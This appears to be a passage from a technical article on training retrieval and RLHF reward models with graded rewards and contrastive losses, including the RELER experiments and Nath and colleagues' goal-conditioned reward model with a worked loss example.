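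The quality of the grades mattered more than the switch from InfoNCE to reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues gave a version of RELER only yes-or-no labels, the smaller Qwen model scored 17.5 instead of 22.7, well below InfoNCE's score. The algorithm matters too, since LambdaLoss did much worse with the same grades. But a better algorithm only helps the model produce the ranking that the grades describe.

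A second experiment trained only the query model, keeping the chat model and the document vectors fixed. The reward depended partly on the answer the chat model wrote after reading the retrieved passages. When the reward combined the quality of the search results and the answer's word overlap with a reference answer, the share of exactly correct answers over seven datasets rose from 32.3 to 33.0 per cent, a small gain from a single run. The method penalised worse-than-average search results without the collapse that Wei and colleagues saw, though it also kept each query's vector close to its original position.

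Neither reward measures what people prefer. If people graded replies to the printer question, RELER could learn to rank a correct explanation above "Same problem here".

### Contrastive terms in a reward model

Reward models can benefit from contrastive training because they already learn from preferences. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) consider the usual ranking loss too sensitive to noisy and ambiguous comparisons. In *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning*, they add an unsupervised contrastive loss, but the model still learns which response people chose only from the ranking loss.

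In Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, the contrastive term uses the preference labels as well. The positive pair consists of the reward model's internal vectors at two points in the preferred response, one later than the other. The negative pair combines a point in the preferred response with a point in the rejected one. If $f^+$ and $f^-$ are the cosine similarities of these pairs, the loss is

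$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)+\lambda\big[-\log\sigma(f^+)-\log(1-\sigma(f^-))\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the contrastive term. With $f^+=0.8$ and $f^-=0.2$, the part in brackets is 1.17, and with the two values exchanged it is 1.77. Partial responses that are heading towards a good ending should therefore become distinguishable from those that aren't, before the response is complete.

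The trained vectors can also be used to judge unfinished text. Nath and colleagues averaged the final vectors of preferred responses to get a "goal" and measured how close a partial solution's vector was to it. By dropping solutions that seemed likely to fail, they could discard up to 55 per cent of the generated tokens when taking a majority vote among several attempts, with similar or better accuracy. They also steered a Llama 3 model towards a goal built from responses that annotators had rated highly, which raised helpfulness by 9.6 per cent over a model with SFT alone. Similarity can guide generation here because people's ratings determined the goal and a language model still writes the text.

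The experiments used mathematics data, in which the "preferred" solution was the one with the correct answer, and the Helpful-Harmless dataset, in which people had chosen between replies. With the contrastive term added, the probability that the reward model would score a correct mathematics solution above an incorrect one rose by up to 0.09. Accuracy on Helpful-Harmless rose by 2.3 per cent. The same loss taught one reward model to recognise correct solutions and another to predict people's choices, because the labels meant different things.
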